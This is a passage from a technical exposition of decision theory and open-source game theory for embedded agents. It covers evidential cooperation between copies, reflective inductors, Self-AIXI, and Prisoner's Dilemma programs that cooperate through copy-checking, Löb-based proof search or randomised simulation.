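| | If the agent cooperates | If the agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of universe A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
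| Probability that the other cooperates | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Agent's expected payoff | 2.46 | 1.72 |

The agent's action is evidence about which universe the agent is in, and this is enough to make cooperation better, even though the action has no effect on the other agent in either universe. A causal reasoner would not update on its own action. It would expect the other agent to cooperate with probability 0.5 whatever it does itself, so it would defect, for an expected payoff of 3 instead of 1.5. If we change the probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2, r falls to 0.68, and the evidential reasoner defects too.

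Meulemans and colleagues call the best plan under the evidential rule an "embedded best response". It is well defined only if the prior gives every finite history a positive probability, a condition they call a "grain of uncertainty". Otherwise the agent might have to condition on an action it considers impossible.

An embedded agent acts differently from an ordinary Bayesian agent only if its prior treats its own program and the rest of the universe as dependent.

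Such a link can also help an agent make predictions. Suppose the prior gives the agent's program and the other agent's program a weight of 1/1000 each. If the programs are independent under the prior, the pair has a weight w of one in a million, and the ln(1/w) bound on the total expected error is 13.8 nats. If the prior makes similar programs more likely to occur together and gives the pair a weight of 1/2000, the bound is 7.6 nats. A lower bound doesn't guarantee smaller errors in every universe, but averaged over all universes according to the prior, the linked beliefs never predict worse than the independent ones.

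### Two copies that do not know they are copies

Meulemans and colleagues apply this to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each agent cares only about the current round. Each agent gives prior probability α to the other agent being a copy of itself, and 1 − α to the other agent's program being drawn independently from a list of deterministic programs. The agents are in fact copies, with the same prior and tie-breaking rule, so they take the same action in every round.

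The example uses payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. With these numbers, an agent should cooperate once its probability of facing a copy exceeds 1/2, whatever it expects from independent programs. Let m_k be the prior probability that a program from the list defects in each of the first k rounds against an opponent that does the same. A copy is certain to match the agent's moves, so after k rounds of mutual defection the agent's probability of facing a copy is α/(α + (1 − α)m_k). If α is 0.2 and m_1, m_2 and m_3 are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.24, play goes like this:

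| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Probability of a copy | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.33 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.45 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.51 | Cooperate |

Both agents cooperate from the fourth round on, because every further match makes a copy at least as likely as before.

This outcome depends on the prior. Suppose programs that always defect against a defector have a total weight of 0.3 in the list. Then m_k never falls below 0.3, the probability that the other agent is a copy never rises above 0.45, and both agents defect forever. In general, the agents learn to cooperate only if α is greater than m/(1 + m), where m is the limit of m_k.

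An agent can also cooperate by mistake. If the opponent in the table were really a program that always defects, the agent would still cooperate in the fourth round and get 0 instead of 1. But one mismatch rules out a deterministic copy, so the agent would defect from then on.

### Why a simplicity prior makes similar agents likelier

The argument for a large α is that similar agents are common and easy to describe. Agents may share an origin, as when several AI systems come from the same base model or organisms share genes. They may also arrive separately at the same solution to a problem. Meulemans and colleagues summarise the resulting prediction rule as "similar agents behave similarly in similar situations".

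Meulemans and colleagues make the argument precise with the Solomonoff prior, which gives a program a weight of 2^(−L) if its shortest description is L bits long. Suppose describing one agent takes 100 bits. Describing a universe with two copies of it takes slightly more, because the description can give the program once and state that it runs twice. Describing a universe with two unrelated agents takes about 200 bits, so the universe with copies has roughly 2^100 times the weight of a universe with any particular unrelated pair. They also prove that a Solomonoff prior always links the agent to its environment to some extent, and that there is no upper limit on how strong the link can be in particular universes.

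The theorem doesn't guarantee that α is large enough for cooperation. There may be up to 2^100 unrelated programs of the same length as the agent, and together they could have as much weight as the single copy. Description lengths also depend on the programming language, which the theorem doesn't specify. Two modellers who both use a simplicity prior could therefore get values of α on opposite sides of the cooperation threshold.

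### The reflective universal inductor

An agent that plans optimally with a Solomonoff prior over ordinary programs is not itself an ordinary program, so its hypotheses leave out every universe that contains it. Meulemans and colleagues first adapt the reflective oracle to give these agents a grain of truth, then introduce an alternative, the reflective universal inductor.

The inductor is a weighted average of the predictions of all programs that can query a certain oracle. The oracle answers questions about the inductor itself, such as whether it gives the next bit a probability above p after some history. As with a reflective oracle, the answer may be random only when the probability is exactly p. An agent can therefore use the inductor to predict other agents that use the same inductor. Meulemans and colleagues prove that at least one such inductor exists for every suitable prior, but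 it is unclear whether there is only one.

When a program may run forever, a reflective oracle fills in the missing probability, while the inductor leaves it out of the average. This keeps the inductor closer to ordinary prediction with a simplicity prior, but it adds two restrictions that reflective oracles don't have. All agents must use the same prior. For each bit it outputs, a program must also fix a limit on its oracle calls before making the first one. An agent facing an infinite future can therefore plan exactly for only a finite number of steps, and has to use predictions of its own behaviour for the rest.

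### Planning by self-prediction

In 2023, Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future actions. It is a variant of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which plans optimally using a prior that favours simpler environments. For each possible action, Self-AIXI estimates the reward it would get by taking that action now and then behaving as it predicts it will. It picks the action with the highest estimate.

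At first, the agent is in effect planning one step ahead. As it observes its own choices, it learns to predict that it will keep improving them this way. Choosing the best action given that prediction is like planning two steps ahead, then three, and so on.

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about its own program separate from its beliefs about the environment, so its action is evidence about its later actions but not about other agents. Wyeth and colleagues point out that one formula in the original paper leaves out even the evidence about later actions, which would make Self-AIXI a one-step causal reasoner instead of an evidential one. They think the formula is probably a mistake.

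Wyeth and colleagues also close a gap in the argument that Self-AIXI eventually behaves like AIXI. The argument requires the agent's own strategy to be among the strategies it considers, but Catt and colleagues didn't construct a class of strategies with this property. Wyeth and colleagues show that the class of strategies computable with a reflective oracle has it.

They leave open another assumption, that the agent is "reasonable off-policy". Roughly, this means that the agent's predicted behaviour isn't much further from optimal after an unexpected action than after an expected one. Suppose an agent gets 0.5 per round by staying in a room, and a button outside pays 1 per round forever once pressed. If the agent predicts that it wouldn't press the button, leaving looks worthless, so it stays. Once outside, it would see that pressing the button is better, but it never gets there to correct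 its prediction. Planning two steps ahead would solve this problem, but any fixed number of steps would be too few if the corridor to the button were long enough.

Meulemans and colleagues later proved that the assumption can fail for Solomonoff priors. For any fixed number of planning steps, they construct a prior and a computable environment in which the agent never converges to a best response, even though its beliefs contain a grain of truth. Their own agents avoid this by planning further ahead as time goes on. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) instead makes Self-AIXI act at random in a small share of rounds, and proves without that assumption that the agent then comes close to optimal play.

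### What evidential agents converge to

Embedded agents don't generally converge to a Nash equilibrium, because a Nash equilibrium evaluates each action with the other agents' strategies held fixed. Meulemans and colleagues define two replacements for it.

In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's strategy is an embedded best response to its own beliefs, and those beliefs give the correct probabilities for everything that actually happens. In the ε version, the probability an agent gives to any event may be wrong by at most ε. Agents converge to this under the following conditions:

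- They play an infinitely repeated game, see every move and know their own payoffs.
- Each agent's prior contains a grain of truth about the whole universe, including the agent's own strategy.
- Each prior also has a grain of uncertainty.
- Every agent plays an exact embedded best response.

For every ε > 0, there is then a round after which the rest of the game is an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium with probability above 1 − ε. If the agents' priors treat their programs as independent, this result reduces to Kalai and Lehrer's convergence to ε-Nash equilibrium.

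An embedded equilibrium adds a common rule that determines what an agent would conclude about the others if it took an action that it never actually takes. The rule is a probability distribution over the universes that the modeller allows, and all the agents know it. Each agent's strategy must be a best response to the others' actual behaviour and to what the rule implies about them after actions the agent never takes. If all the agents use the same prior, play eventually comes close to that of an ε-embedded equilibrium.

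Every Nash equilibrium is also an embedded equilibrium, under the rule that the others' strategies stay fixed. Under the rule that copies always make the same choice, mutual cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma is an embedded equilibrium, although it is neither a Nash equilibrium nor a correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, an agent that considers ignoring its signal expects the others to keep following theirs, so the signals give it no reason to cooperate when defecting has a higher payoff.

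The idea behind these equilibria comes from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (Spohn 2003) defines a dependency equilibrium as a joint probability distribution over the players' actions in which every action with positive probability has the highest expected payoff for its player, where each action's expected payoff is conditional on the player taking it. Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, explains that his philosophical motive for the concept is to rationalise cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

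With the payoffs used here, both players cooperating with certainty is a dependency equilibrium, and so is both defecting with certainty. In another, each player cooperates half the time and their actions match with probability 5/7. Cooperating and defecting then have the same expected payoff of 15/7, or about 2.14. Mutual cooperation is the Pareto-optimal dependency equilibrium, but the definition alone doesn't explain why players would reach it. The convergence theorem of Meulemans and colleagues supplies a learning process, and it allows the agents to have different beliefs about actions they never take.

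### The causal objection and the evidential reply

A causal theorist objects that the other agent's program is already fixed when the agent chooses, and that defecting gives the agent a better outcome than cooperating whatever that program does. On this view, an evidential reasoner who cooperates gives up the gain from defecting to get evidence that the other agent will cooperate, which its choice can't affect.

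The example with two universes makes the objection clearer. In universe A, the expected payoff is 4.6 for defecting and 2.7 for cooperating. In universe B, it is 1.4 for defecting and 0.3 for cooperating. The agent knows that it is in one of these universes and that defecting is better in both, yet it would cooperate if it followed the evidential rule.

Evidential theorists reply that causal independence doesn't imply evidential independence. Spohn and Radzvilas, in *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems*, note that Nash equilibrium, when interpreted as an equilibrium of beliefs, has always relied on this inference. The inference fails for copies, because their common code makes one copy's action informative about the other's. Exact deterministic copies can't choose differently, so neither can get the payoff of 5 for defecting while the other cooperates,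 which is what makes defection attractive to a causal reasoner. Two evidential copies both cooperate and get 3 each, while two causal copies both defect and get 1 each.

A causal theorist can accept all of this and still defect. Evidential copies do better, which shows that it is good to have been built with a certain program, but an agent that is already running its program can't choose which one that is. Spohn's own answer stays closer to causal thinking, using a reflexive point of view that includes the players' decision processes in the causal picture. As Meulemans and colleagues describe it, this allows causal links between the decision processes, so correlated choices need not conflict with a causal account.

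Meulemans and colleagues adopt the evidential rule because it opens new routes to cooperation and because it suits current machine-learning models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent causal interventions. These are good reasons to study the rule, but neither resolves the objection. They set aside functional decision theory, a rival to both rules, because it is hard to formalise in their setting.

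### Beliefs about actions never taken

Whichever rule a modeller chooses, the agents' beliefs must fit what happens and survive further evidence. These requirements place few limits on beliefs about actions the agents never take, and evidential cooperation depends on such beliefs. For example, two copies that always cooperate each believe that if they defected, the other would too, but they never test this belief because neither defects.

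Conditional probability is undefined when the action conditioned on has probability zero, so Spohn and Meulemans et al. define the missing belief as a limit. Suppose mutual cooperation has probability 1 − ε and mutual defection has probability ε. For any positive ε, an agent that defects can be certain that the other defects too, and this remains true in the limit as ε goes to zero. If each agent instead defects by mistake independently with probability ε, then when one agent defects, the other almost certainly cooperates, so defecting is worth nearly 5.

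In the limit, both sets of beliefs correctly predict permanent cooperation. Under the evidential rule, cooperating is optimal given the first set but not the second, and the agents cannot learn from observation which set is right as long as they keep cooperating.

Causal agents can also be wrong about actions they never take, but in repeated games with known payoffs, there is always a Nash equilibrium that produces the same observed moves as theirs. Meulemans and colleagues show that evidential agents lack a similar guarantee, because some subjective embedded equilibria lead to play that no embedded equilibrium reproduces.

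If the agents must also learn how the game works, the choice between the rules matters less. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic strategies can then be a subjective equilibrium of either kind, given suitable beliefs. For example, each agent might believe, without ever testing it, that every other course of action leads to disaster. In the same setting, even an ordinary Bayesian agent can learn to cooperate with its copy, because it comes to believe mistakenly that its environment copies its actions, so that cooperating causes the other agent to cooperate. Nothing it observes contradicts this belief.

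Agents usually test such beliefs by occasionally acting at random, but this can destroy cooperation between copies. Suppose each copy normally cooperates but defects in a random 1% of rounds, chosen independently of the other copy. When one copy defects, the other still cooperates 99% of the time. An agent whose beliefs contain a grain of truth learns this and then expects 4.96 from defecting and 2.97 from cooperating, so even an evidential reasoner prefers to defect. If both copies instead generate pseudorandom numbers from the same seed, they defect in the same rounds, and each continues to find that the other's action matches its own.

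## Predicting from the full source code by proof or by simulation

An agent that can read its opponent's source code can compare it with its own to tell whether it faces a copy, so it doesn't need a prior for this. If the code differs, the agent can try to predict what the other program will do. Without a reflective oracle, it has to do this by ordinary computation, and two programs that simply run each other never finish. A program can avoid this by looking for a proof about the other program's action, or by running the other program but stopping at random.

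Throughout this section, each program receives the other's exact text, and the players are the people or organisations that submit the programs. The game is a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0.

### Cooperating only with exact copies

The simplest program that uses its opponent's code cooperates if that code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this copy-checker, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's copy-checker defects, so the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the two copy-checkers form a program equilibrium, even though mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium of the game itself.

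Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) notes that Preston McAfee (1984), Howard (1988) and Ariel Rubinstein (1998) had already described the same copy-checking program.

Tennenholtz also proved that payoffs are possible in a program equilibrium if and only if the players can produce them with independent mixed strategies and each player gets at least its minmax payoff, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. For example, both programs could cooperate with probability 1/2 if their texts match and always defect if they don't, which gives each player an expected payoff of 2.25 when the texts match. Many outcomes meet these conditions, including mutual defection, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one over another.

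The copy-checker cooperates only if both players submit exactly the same text. In the interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), the game theorist Caspar Oesterheld points out that one extra space in one program would make both defect. The same would happen if one player wrote "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" and the other wrote "if the programs match, cooperate, otherwise defect". Each player would then get 1, even though both wrote programs meant to cooperate.

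A looser comparison of texts can be worse. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which programs looked for particular words in their opponent's code. The winner, as he remembers it, contained those words but defected.

### Cooperating after finding a proof

A program can instead check what its opponent will do, however the opponent's code is written. DupocBot, whose name stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches for a proof of up to k characters that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues studied a version with no limit on proof length and called it FairBot.

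The proofs use a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Each program is assigned a Gödel number, so statements about programs can be written as statements about numbers. The system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, so DupocBot never finds a proof that a defecting opponent such as DefectBot cooperates, and it defects in return. There is a short proof that CooperateBot cooperates, and DupocBot cooperates with it if k is large enough to include that proof.

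DupocBot and its copy both cooperate if k is large enough. This is hard to see because each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates. That looks like the endless loop again, with proofs about proofs in place of simulations inside simulations. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports that, of about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty asked, about 95% thought both searches would end without finding a proof and both programs would defect.

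### Why two such programs cooperate

The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let C be the statement "DupocBot cooperates with its copy", and ignore the limit on proof length for now. If C has a proof, DupocBot will find it and cooperate, which makes C true. The formal system can prove this conditional from DupocBot's code. Löb's theorem states that whenever a system can prove "if C has a proof, then C is true", it can also prove C. The argument goes like this:

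1. Write a sentence Ψ that means "if Ψ has a proof, then C is true". A sentence can refer to itself by much the same trick that lets a program fetch its own source code.
2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove the statement "Ψ has a proof".
3. Ψ and "Ψ has a proof" together imply C. So if Ψ has a proof, C has one too.
4. If C has a proof, C is true, because DupocBot finds the proof and cooperates.
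5. Steps 3 and 4 together show that if Ψ has a proof, C is true. But this is exactly what Ψ means, so we have just proved Ψ.
6. Since Ψ has a proof, C is true. The system can carry out all of these steps itself, so it has a proof of C.

Each program finds a finite, self-referential proof, which replaces the endless chain of proofs about proofs. Neither program has to cooperate first or reproduce the other's search.

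The same reasoning doesn't prove that DupocBot defects against its copy. Step 4 relies on DupocBot's code making it cooperate when it finds a proof of cooperation, but nothing in the code makes it defect because of a proof that it defects. The argument would instead need the proof system to prove that whatever it proves is true, and Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system can't do this for every statement.

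CupodBot follows the opposite rule and cooperates unless it finds a proof of up to k characters that its opponent defects. If two copies play each other, a proof that they defect would make them defect, so its conclusion would be true. Critch and colleagues use Löb's theorem to show that such a proof exists when k is large, so both copies defect. They get 1 each, even though they cooperate by default, while two copies of a program that requires proof of cooperation get 3 each.

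### Limiting the length of the proofs

Without a limit on proof length, DupocBot wouldn't be a program in the usual sense, because no program can decide for every statement whether it has a proof. The limit k guarantees that the search ends, but also means Löb's argument has to fit within k characters. Each step makes the proof longer, so even if a proof of Ψ fits within the limit, the proof of C built from it might not.

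Critch (2016) solved this problem in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, which appeared in a journal in 2019. The method is to write one argument that covers every k and then insert the value of k that the program uses. Writing k takes roughly log k digits, so the finished proof grows much more slowly than the limit. Raising k from a million to a billion multiplies the limit by 1,000 but adds only three digits to k. The theorem shows that beyond some threshold the proof fits and both programs cooperate, but it doesn't calculate the threshold.

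A low limit can lead to mistakes even against very simple opponents. Critch and colleagues give the example of CupodBot facing DefectBot. With a limit of 10 characters, CupodBot can't find a proof that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds a proof and defects.

Proof-searching programs, unlike copy-checkers, can cooperate without having the same code. Critch proves that two programs cooperate if each cooperates whenever it can prove, within a limit on proof length, that its opponent cooperates. Each program's basic limit must be large enough, and the limit must increase fast enough with the length of the opponent's code. It has to increase because a proof about a long program may have to write the program out. The result holds even if one program is in Python and the other is in C++.

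The method also works for programs that randomize their actions. Critch and colleagues describe a version that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q, and otherwise it defects. For large k and q of at least 1/2, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1. If their random choices are independent, the bound rises to q². For q = 0.9, these bounds are 0.8 and 0.81.

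### DupocBot against CupodBot

When DupocBot faces CupodBot with the same limit k, Löb's theorem doesn't directly settle the outcome, because neither program's prediction about the other makes that prediction true. If DupocBot proves that CupodBot cooperates, DupocBot cooperates too, but that doesn't make CupodBot cooperate. Critch and colleagues conjectured that for large k, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. They considered an argument from symmetry, because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in either program gives the other. But the swap also has to work inside the proof system, and they couldn't assume that it would.

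*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* settles the question by choosing a proof system in which the exchange does work. The system adds symbols for the two actions to Peano arithmetic, with an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, but not which is which. Exchanging the symbols throughout any proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. The outcome follows in three steps:

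1. DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it, while CupodBot looks for a proof that DupocBot defects against it. Exchanging the actions turns either statement into the other, so either both programs find a proof or neither does.
2. Suppose both find one. CupodBot then defects, but DupocBot has a proof that CupodBot cooperates. This is impossible in a sound system.
3. So neither finds a proof, and each takes its default action. DupocBot defects and gets 5, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

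This holds for every k. It also shows that a failed proof search doesn't mean the statement is false. CupodBot does cooperate, but DupocBot can't prove this within the limit, so it defects without having established anything about what CupodBot will do.

### What the Lean formalisation checks

Arguments of this kind are easy to get wrong. Critch and colleagues described a program that defects if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and said it would cooperate with CooperateBot. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* shows that the program defects against every opponent once k is large enough. A statement of the form "if I cooperate, then..." is true whenever the program doesn't cooperate. A proof of the statement would make the program defect, which would make the statement true, so Löb's theorem applies whatever the opponent does.

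The 2026 paper includes proofs of its results in Lean 4 to rule out such mistakes. Lean 4 is a language for mathematical proofs that a small piece of software, the kernel, can check step by step. The formalisation has about 159,000 lines, mostly written by AI agents. It covers the proof system, the bounded version of Löb's theorem, the argument from exchanging the actions, and the outcomes when the programs interact. Readers don't have to trust whoever wrote the proofs, but they do have to check that ten basic definitions, such as the definition of a proof's length, capture the intended ideas.

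The formalisation also removes an assumption from the bounded version of Löb's theorem. Step 2 of Löb's argument requires the system to verify its own proofs, and Critch and colleagues assumed that the length of this verification is at most proportional to the length of the original proof. The formalisation proves a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, and shows that this is enough. More than half of the Lean code is for this result.

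Twelve programs can meet in 78 pairs, including each program paired with a copy of itself. The formalisation determines the outcome for 69 pairs. The other nine depend on an open problem in logic. In one of them, DupocBot meets a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent is CupodBot. Against DupocBot this search fails, so the program cooperates. To cooperate too, DupocBot needs a proof of at most k characters that a search through all proofs of up to k characters fails. Nobody knows whether such a short proof exists.

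DupocBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 3, although it could get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to take advantage of CooperateBot. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot, so it defects against CooperateBot, as Binmore would expect of a rational player. With no limit on proof length, PrudentBot uses a stronger proof system for the second test, and it cooperates with DupocBot and with its own copy. With a common limit k, the second test requires a short proof that DupocBot's search fails, so the outcome is again unknown.

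### Simulating the opponent with a random stop

Simulation can also lead to cooperation if the programs sometimes act without simulating each other. Oesterheld introduced a program of this kind, the ε-grounded FairBot, in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018). It works as follows:

1. With probability ε, cooperate immediately.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program on this program's own text and take whatever action it takes.

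When two copies meet, each run stops with probability ε and otherwise starts another run inside it. The probability of more than n runs is (1 − ε)^n, which approaches 0 as n increases, so the process halts with probability 1, after 1/ε runs on average. For ε = 0.1, the average is 10 runs, and the probability of more than 50 is about 0.005.

Two copies always cooperate with each other for any ε above zero. The innermost run cooperates without simulating anything, the run that started it copies this action, and so on back to the original program.

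Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, where each nested run corresponds to a round of a repeated game. The innermost run is like the first round, in which tit-for-tat cooperates, and every later run copies the opponent's move from the run before. The same method can turn other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs for a single round, if they react only to the opponent's last move.

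### How large ε can be

The probability ε makes the program halt, but it also gives the opponent a chance to exploit the program. An opponent that always defects meets cooperation with probability ε and defection otherwise, so it gets 5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε on average. Cooperating gives 3, so defecting is better only if ε is above 1/2.

A program that randomises can gain at smaller values of ε. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability q whenever it runs on the ε-grounded FairBot's text. FairBot then cooperates with probability c = ε + (1 − ε)q. The simulated opponent and the real one use different random bits, so the two programs' actions are independent. The opponent's expected payoff is

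3qc + (1 − q)(1 + 4c) = 1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)q − (1 − ε)q².

At q = 1, the opponent's payoff is 3 and its slope is 1 − 3ε. If ε is above 1/3, this slope is negative, so the opponent can gain by cooperating slightly less often. If ε is 1/3 or less, the slope at q = 1 is zero or positive. Because the q² term is negative, the slope falls as q increases, so it must be positive at every smaller q. The payoff therefore rises all the way to q = 1, and always cooperating is a best response.

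| ε | Payoff from always defecting | Best probability of cooperating | Payoff from cooperating with that probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 2.6 | 0.83 | 3.02 |
| 0.6 | 3.4 | 0 | 3.4 |

The two thresholds differ because defecting gains 2 against a program that cooperates (5 instead of 3) but only 1 against a program that defects (1 instead of 0). An opponent that defects occasionally usually gains 2 when it does, because FairBot still usually cooperates. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, with which defecting always gains 1, so both thresholds are 2/3.

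These calculations assume that the opponent's program eventually outputs an action. Oesterheld's note either bans programs that run forever or assigns them a default action, such as defection.

### Simulation with more than two players

With three players, each program has two others to simulate. If it simulates both with probability 1 − ε, each run starts 2(1 − ε) new runs on average, or 1.8 when ε = 0.1. This average is more than 1 whenever ε is below 1/2, so the number of unfinished runs can grow without end.

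A program could simulate just one opponent, chosen at random, but it might then punish the wrong player. If it sees the second player defect, it can't tell whether that player defected first or was punishing the third.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this with a shared list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, the program acts immediately. Otherwise, it simulates all the programs, giving them the list with one or more numbers removed from the front. This lowers their counts, and the nesting ends when the count reaches zero. A program can't detect that it is being simulated, because a shortened random list looks like any other.

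With this method, simulating programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player more than its minmax payoff. Cooper and colleagues also prove that without shared random numbers, simulating programs can't sustain every outcome that copy-checkers can.

### Comparing proof and simulation

The following table shows how three of the programs behave:

| | Copy-checker | DupocBot | ε-grounded FairBot |
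|---|---|---|---|
| Against its exact copy | Cooperates | Cooperates if k is large enough | Cooperates |
| Against a reworded copy | Defects | Cooperates if k is large enough | Cooperates |
| Against CooperateBot | Defects | Cooperates if k is large enough | Cooperates |
| Against DefectBot | Defects | Defects | Cooperates with probability ε |
| Work needed against its copy | One comparison of texts | Up to exponential in k | 1/ε runs on average |

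Proof search is slow if a program tries every possible text in order. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, there are more than 10^30 possible 100-symbol texts. Critch and colleagues reply that a program can try the most promising proofs first. If two copies of DupocBot start with the proof that they cooperate, they finish almost immediately. But a designer who doesn't know the opponent's code in advance can't prepare the right proof, so the search has to be more general and therefore slower.

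Simulation takes little compute if the opponent's program needs little to run. A smaller ε lowers a defector's payoff but requires more runs. For example, reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the payoff from 1.4 to 1.04 and raises the average number of runs from 10 to 100.

Simulation also works with programs that are hard to analyse. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network, but an ε-grounded FairBot only has to run it. An ε-grounded FairBot also treats two programs alike if they behave the same way, whereas DupocBot might cooperate with one and defect against the other because only one has a short enough proof that it will cooperate. Critch and colleagues see an advantage in this difference in treatment, since it rewards designers for writing code that others can easily check.

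Both methods are much more robust than copy-checking to changes in how the opponent's code is written, but their robustness is hard to measure. Oesterheld tells Filan that researchers have an intuitive idea of robustness but usually don't define it formally.

Programs that use different methods can cooperate with each other. Oesterheld proves this for DupocBot and the ε-grounded FairBot, again using Löb's theorem. If there is a proof that FairBot cooperates with DupocBot, DupocBot cooperates. If DupocBot cooperates, FairBot also cooperates, either immediately or by copying it. So if there is a proof that FairBot cooperates, FairBot does cooperate, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The argument ignores the limit on proof length, as the original version of the theorem does.

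PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with FairBot. Its second test requires the opponent to defect against DefectBot, but FairBot does so only with probability 1 − ε. Oesterheld therefore relaxes the test to require defection with probability at least θ, where θ is no more than 1 − ε. Copy-checkers aren't compatible with any of these programs.

Compatibility doesn't guarantee that players will submit cooperative programs, since two copies of DefectBot are also a program equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* simulates populations of eight kinds of program, including DupocBot and DefectBot, in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations reach full cooperation if DupocBot fails to find a proof in the two undecided pairs among these programs, and 95.9% do if it succeeds.

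### Commitments that are not best responses

DupocBot and the ε-grounded FairBot don't choose their actions by comparing payoffs. Once DupocBot has proved that its copy will cooperate, it should defect according to the causal rule, to get 5 instead of 3. It cooperates anyway, so its action is suboptimal by that rule even though its belief is correct.

Critch replies that DupocBot can't cooperate while its opponent defects. If the opponent were a program that defected here, DupocBot would find no proof that the opponent cooperates and would defect too. The opponent's cooperation benefits its player because DupocBot can work out from the code, before the opponent acts, that the opponent will cooperate.

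These programs are therefore conditional commitments, and the best response is the choice of program rather than its action. The programs' beliefs about each other can still be correct and stable, because further computation can't overturn a valid proof. But the programs are not stable if stability also requires each action to be optimal by the causal rule. The player who submits a program may still be rational, so it is unclear whether the model assumes that the player or the program is rational.

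A program that used the proof only to predict its opponent's action, and then chose the action with the higher payoff, would always defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. DupocBot could never prove that such a program cooperates, so both would defect and get a payoff of 1 each.

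## Modelling partial or noisy access to the source code

An agent often knows something about its opponent's program without having the full text. It may have tested the program on a few inputs, or it may know only that the same developer wrote both programs. The modeller has to specify exactly what the agent receives. This could be a belief about which program it faces, a single number measuring how similar the two programs are, or an exact prediction that the agent gives up some payoff to obtain. An agent might also receive nothing but still suspect that its opponent would notice a change of plan.

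These models differ in whether the information is credible, whether both players know where it comes from, and whether the agent's belief is the one Bayes' rule gives. As before, players submit programs for one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 unless stated otherwise.

### Giving the program a belief instead of the code

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* gives each program a belief about the opponent's source code instead of the code itself. The players choose programs from a finite list that is common knowledge. A transparency map τ assigns each program π a belief τ(π), which is a probability distribution over the list. If the opponent submits π, the agent's program receives τ(π) as input and outputs an action. A pair of programs is an equilibrium under τ if neither player gains by submitting a different program.

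Consider a list of three programs: CooperateBot, DefectBot and a program called Careful, which cooperates if its belief gives Careful a probability of at least 0.6. The map gives the opponent's true program probability 0.7 and each of the others 0.15:

| Opponent submits | Belief in CooperateBot | Belief in Careful | Belief in DefectBot | Careful's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.15 | Defect |
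| Careful | 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.15 | Cooperate |
| DefectBot | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.7 | Defect |

If both players submit Careful, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. A player who switches to DefectBot gets 1, and one who switches to CooperateBot gets 0, so both players submitting Careful is an equilibrium.

Let w be the probability that the map gives to the true program, with the rest split equally between the other two. When w is 1, a program learns exactly which opponent it faces, as it would from the full source code. When w is 1/3, it forms the same belief whichever opponent it faces, so choosing a program amounts to choosing an action. Between these values, two copies of Careful cooperate only if w is at least 0.6.

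Lowering Careful's threshold doesn't always help. With a threshold of 0.3 and w = 0.35, two copies of Careful cooperate. But Careful also assigns a probability of 0.325 to DefectBot cooperating, so it cooperates with DefectBot. Either player could therefore switch to DefectBot and get a payoff of 5.

The programs from the previous section can also take beliefs as input. Each one works out what it would do against every program on the list, then cooperates if the programs it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α, its caution level. In this form, DupocBot can be exploited, even though it normally cooperates only after proving that its opponent will. Its proofs are about the programs that its belief makes likely, and a misleading map can give a high probability to programs that would cooperate with it when the opponent is actually a defector.

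### When a player can change programs unnoticed

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium under every transparency map, because two programs that always defect do so regardless of their beliefs. Whether any other outcome is possible depends on what the map reveals about behaviour.

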